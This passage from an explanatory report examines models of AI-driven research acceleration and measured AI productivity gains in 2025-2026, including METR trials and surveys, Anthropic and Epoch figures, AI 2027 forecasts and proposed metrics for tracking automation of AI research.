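Superintelligence comes 22 years earlier in the second row, although R never approaches 1. In the third row, R exceeds 1 only briefly and falls below it before AGI, yet the wait for superintelligence shrinks by 71 years. Burtsev chose these values to show different patterns and had no data to estimate them from. In the model, crossing the threshold need not produce a visible break, and AI can speed up progress considerably without crossing it.

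R eventually falls in every run because progress gets harder near the limit. A new scientific idea could move the limit outwards and start another period of acceleration.

He also finds that a group of companies can be above the threshold even when each company alone is below it, if they learn enough from one another. In his example, an open research community goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for secretive companies, even though the open community puts in 20 per cent less research effort. A calibration based on one company's staff could miss this effect.

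In the basic version of Burtsev's model, extra compute speeds up research without changing R, because he treats it as coming from outside the loop. Davidson and colleagues place it inside the loop, where it belongs if AI revenue pays for it.

The time each cycle takes also limits the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, argues that models based on growth economics overlook this limit. They assume that each improvement speeds up research immediately, which is partly why their equations so easily reach infinity in a finite time. If building and using an improved AI always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 rounds of improvement in a year, and capability stays finite however large the improvement in each round.

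Growth can still be faster than exponential under that limit, so the objection applies to the six-year singularity in the innovation-network simulation but largely does not affect the 15 per cent threshold, because Cunningham and colleagues ask only whether progress speeds up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also points out that Davidson and colleagues model AI that becomes cheaper to run, not more intelligent. Since AI researchers could pursue both, progress might be faster than that model predicts.

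### The data that AI companies could publish

Better theory would not narrow the range of estimates much while u is almost unknown. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that AI companies could make and share.

| Quantity | Requested data |
|---|---|
| Return to research (r) | Training compute of models since 2024; research staff by role and seniority; spending on experiments; total research spending and the prices of its inputs |
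| Response of research effort to capability (u) | Spending on running AI for research; randomised trials of the benefit from more capable AI; AI's results on real training problems; the share of technical advances that AI produces |
| Response of capability to efficiency (c) | Gains in algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training |
| Economic loops | Revenue over time; spending on data; how better AI changes the cost of raising money |

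They also want company staff to describe, in unstructured interviews with well-designed questions, where AI is still weaker than human researchers, because a single productivity figure does not show whether AI lacks research taste or fails at carrying out experiments.

Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, wrote in their METR note that companies had released much useful data in the previous six months, including the reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

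The published figures are not yet enough to tell whether the condition holds. OpenAI reported how much coding AI's share of its research compute grew, but not the share itself. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the amount of research a line of code represents varies. To estimate u, a company would have to give comparable teams AI systems of different capability and compare how much research each team completes.

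## Measured research speed-ups, 2025 to 2026

Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work in 2025 and 2026 range from a 19 per cent slowdown to an eightfold gain. They differ partly because some measure how much code people write, while others measure how long a task takes, how much useful research is produced, or how fast AI capabilities grow. Takeoff models depend on how AI affects the growth of capabilities, but most estimates measure code or time.

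### Code written

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines regardless of their quality.

The company stands to gain from high figures. It published them while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). It also used them to argue that the world should have the option of pausing AI development, and rapid progress makes that argument more urgent.

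Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so they were presumably worth much less to the company than that time.

Epoch AI tried to account for the difficulty of code as well as its length. It used the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each of 7,524 merged changes and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI, and Epoch added up the hours for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of their working days contained work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI. The share was 2 per cent in the second quarter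 of 2025 and about 1 per cent in the second half of that year.

Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. Even so, about three-quarters of the days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work, compared with the 32 hours' worth an engineer would produce in an eight-hour day at four times the usual rate. Either these engineers rarely work at that rate, or they spend much of their time on things that don't show up in the repository, such as reviewing code.

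### Time saved on tasks

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers to compare how long work takes with and without AI. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and outside experts had predicted a cut of 38 to 39 per cent, according to METR's summary on 3Blue1Brown's website.

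The tools in that trial are now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
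| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18 per cent cut in task time means completing about 1.2 times as many tasks per hour. Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial did not clearly show a speed-up.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

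The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's judgement, and developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

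Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly academics, engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

The gap arises because people take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. That counts as a large gain in speed even if the project hardly needed a dashboard. Value is the better measure for forecasting research progress, though it is harder for people to judge.

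Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR was measuring a slowdown in March 2025, although it studied different people and measured time instead of value.

Other evidence suggests that the survey figures are too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been most likely to do so. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

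The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues took from the Claude Mythos Preview system card for their calibration comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work of low value. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about such details, and expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

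METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys tend to consider how long their current tasks, which they chose with AI in mind, would take without it. Part of the difference between the two surveys may still be real, because Anthropic's staff were using a stronger model than the public had.

### Tests of research itself

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved.

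METR's NanoGPT test shows how much the starting point matters. Since May 2024, programmers had set 82 records for training this small language model, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR started its AI agents from record 78, when people had already found many of the improvements, and gave each run a budget of roughly $10,000.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no speed-up beyond random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2026). METR roughly prices each 1 per cent at $2,500 of human labour, so Opus 4.8's improvement was worth about $3,750, much less than the cost of a full run. Human work on the project had been worth about $250,000 in total.

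The expenditure horizon, the budget up to which AI is better value than people, was between zero and about $3,300. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents ran them wastefully, but it doubts that a more efficient set-up would have led to larger improvements. METR tested only AI working alone and did not include stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

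Agents can do much better on a new problem with a clear score. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

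The evidence is weaker for research taste, which guides the choice of what to work on. Anthropic identified 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

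By September 2026 both companies were making broader claims. Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

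Neither claim shows how much more research Anthropic gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects that people used to lead, the company's output could rise a great deal or not at all. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam concluded that OpenAI's results on its real research tasks were flat.

### From faster coding to faster progress

A large coding speed-up can have a small effect on AI progress because the gain shrinks at each step. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time, and AI makes it four times as fast. Work that used to take eight hours now takes five, so the researcher gets 1.6 times as much done.

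Research also needs compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in one version of the 2026 calibration, research effort rises by a factor of only 1.17. If algorithmic progress speeds up by the same factor and accounts for half of AI progress, while compute keeps growing as before, overall AI progress is about 8 per cent faster.

| Coding speed-up | Researcher's output | Algorithmic progress | AI progress as a whole |
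|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.13 |

New bottlenecks can reduce the gain further. Anthropic says human review of code has become one, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

The table could also understate the speed-up, because it leaves out the better use of chips that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from near-instant coding. None of the studies above measures this effect, so they cannot rule it out.

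Direct measurements of capability growth would include all such effects, but METR points out that they lag, because a research gain becomes visible only after a company has built it into a model. They also mix AI's contribution with those of human researchers and extra compute. For example, the faster growth in METR's time horizons began too early for AI tools to explain much of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with large gains in coding, since in the table even unlimited coding speed falls far short of doubling the pace of progress.

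### AI 2027 against the record

AI 2027 put the progress multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026. If labour is again a third of research effort, researchers would need to be about 3.4 times as productive to reach it. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey imply a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.3, while the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff implies about 1.6. The scenario's figure therefore looks too high unless Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity almost correctly, or AI was also making better use of the chips.

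The scenario's multiplier then rises much more steeply. Reaching 3 in January 2027 would require a 27-fold gain in productivity on the same assumptions. METR's respondents expected a 2.5-fold gain by March. AI would almost certainly have to improve the choice of experiments for the multiplier to get that high.

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. According to the technology company Apolo, they found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Progress on a coding benchmark and AI's boost to research were behind the forecast. Most of the qualitative predictions had come true, and OpenAI's revenue had exceeded the predicted $18 billion or so. The shortfall on research speed is more credible because forecasters have a reason to grade themselves generously.

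At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027. This estimate is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was mid-2028.

Companies' priorities may explain part of the shortfall. FutureSearch, which had forecast a later date than AI 2027 did, reviewed the leading companies about six months after the scenario came out. Its review, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*, found that only Anthropic was putting heavy emphasis on using coding agents to speed up its own research. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app. OpenAI later reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used for coding AI, which suggests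 that its priorities changed in 2026.

In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave it 8 per cent. If algorithms account for half of progress and compute grows at its usual rate, a threefold acceleration requires a progress multiplier of 5. In AI 2027, the multiplier passes 5 between March and June 2027.

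### Better measurements

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. It recommends using several together because each can mislead. For example, a company's researcher headcount might fall as AI does more of the work, but it might also rise, because AI makes people more valuable until it can replace them completely.

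Several of the metrics would help separate the quantities that current figures confuse:

- Randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together would show whether people still add anything on research tasks.
- Software that classifies what researchers do on their screens could show whether they are moving from writing code to directing and checking AI.
- The share of compute used to run AI inside the company, and the share of research spending that goes on compute, would show how far AI is replacing labour.
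- Regular estimates of how much less compute a given result needs would track progress itself, though they would not show whether AI caused it.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare productivity gains in safety teams and other teams, since AI could speed up one kind of research more than the other. They propose recording how many defects appear in AI-generated work under different levels of human review. In a related test, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its code. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

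Companies may not publish all of this voluntarily. Chan and colleagues expect them to advertise strong results and perhaps leave out weak ones. Data on compute and decisions could also reveal their strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that these metrics are lagging proxies and that Chan and colleagues give no clear level at which automation becomes excessive. The missing threshold is a problem for a company or regulator deciding when to intervene. It matters less for forecasting, where even a rough trend in research output would improve on counts of merged code. The metrics are also not all lagging, because tests of AI on research tasks can reveal an ability before a company relies on it.
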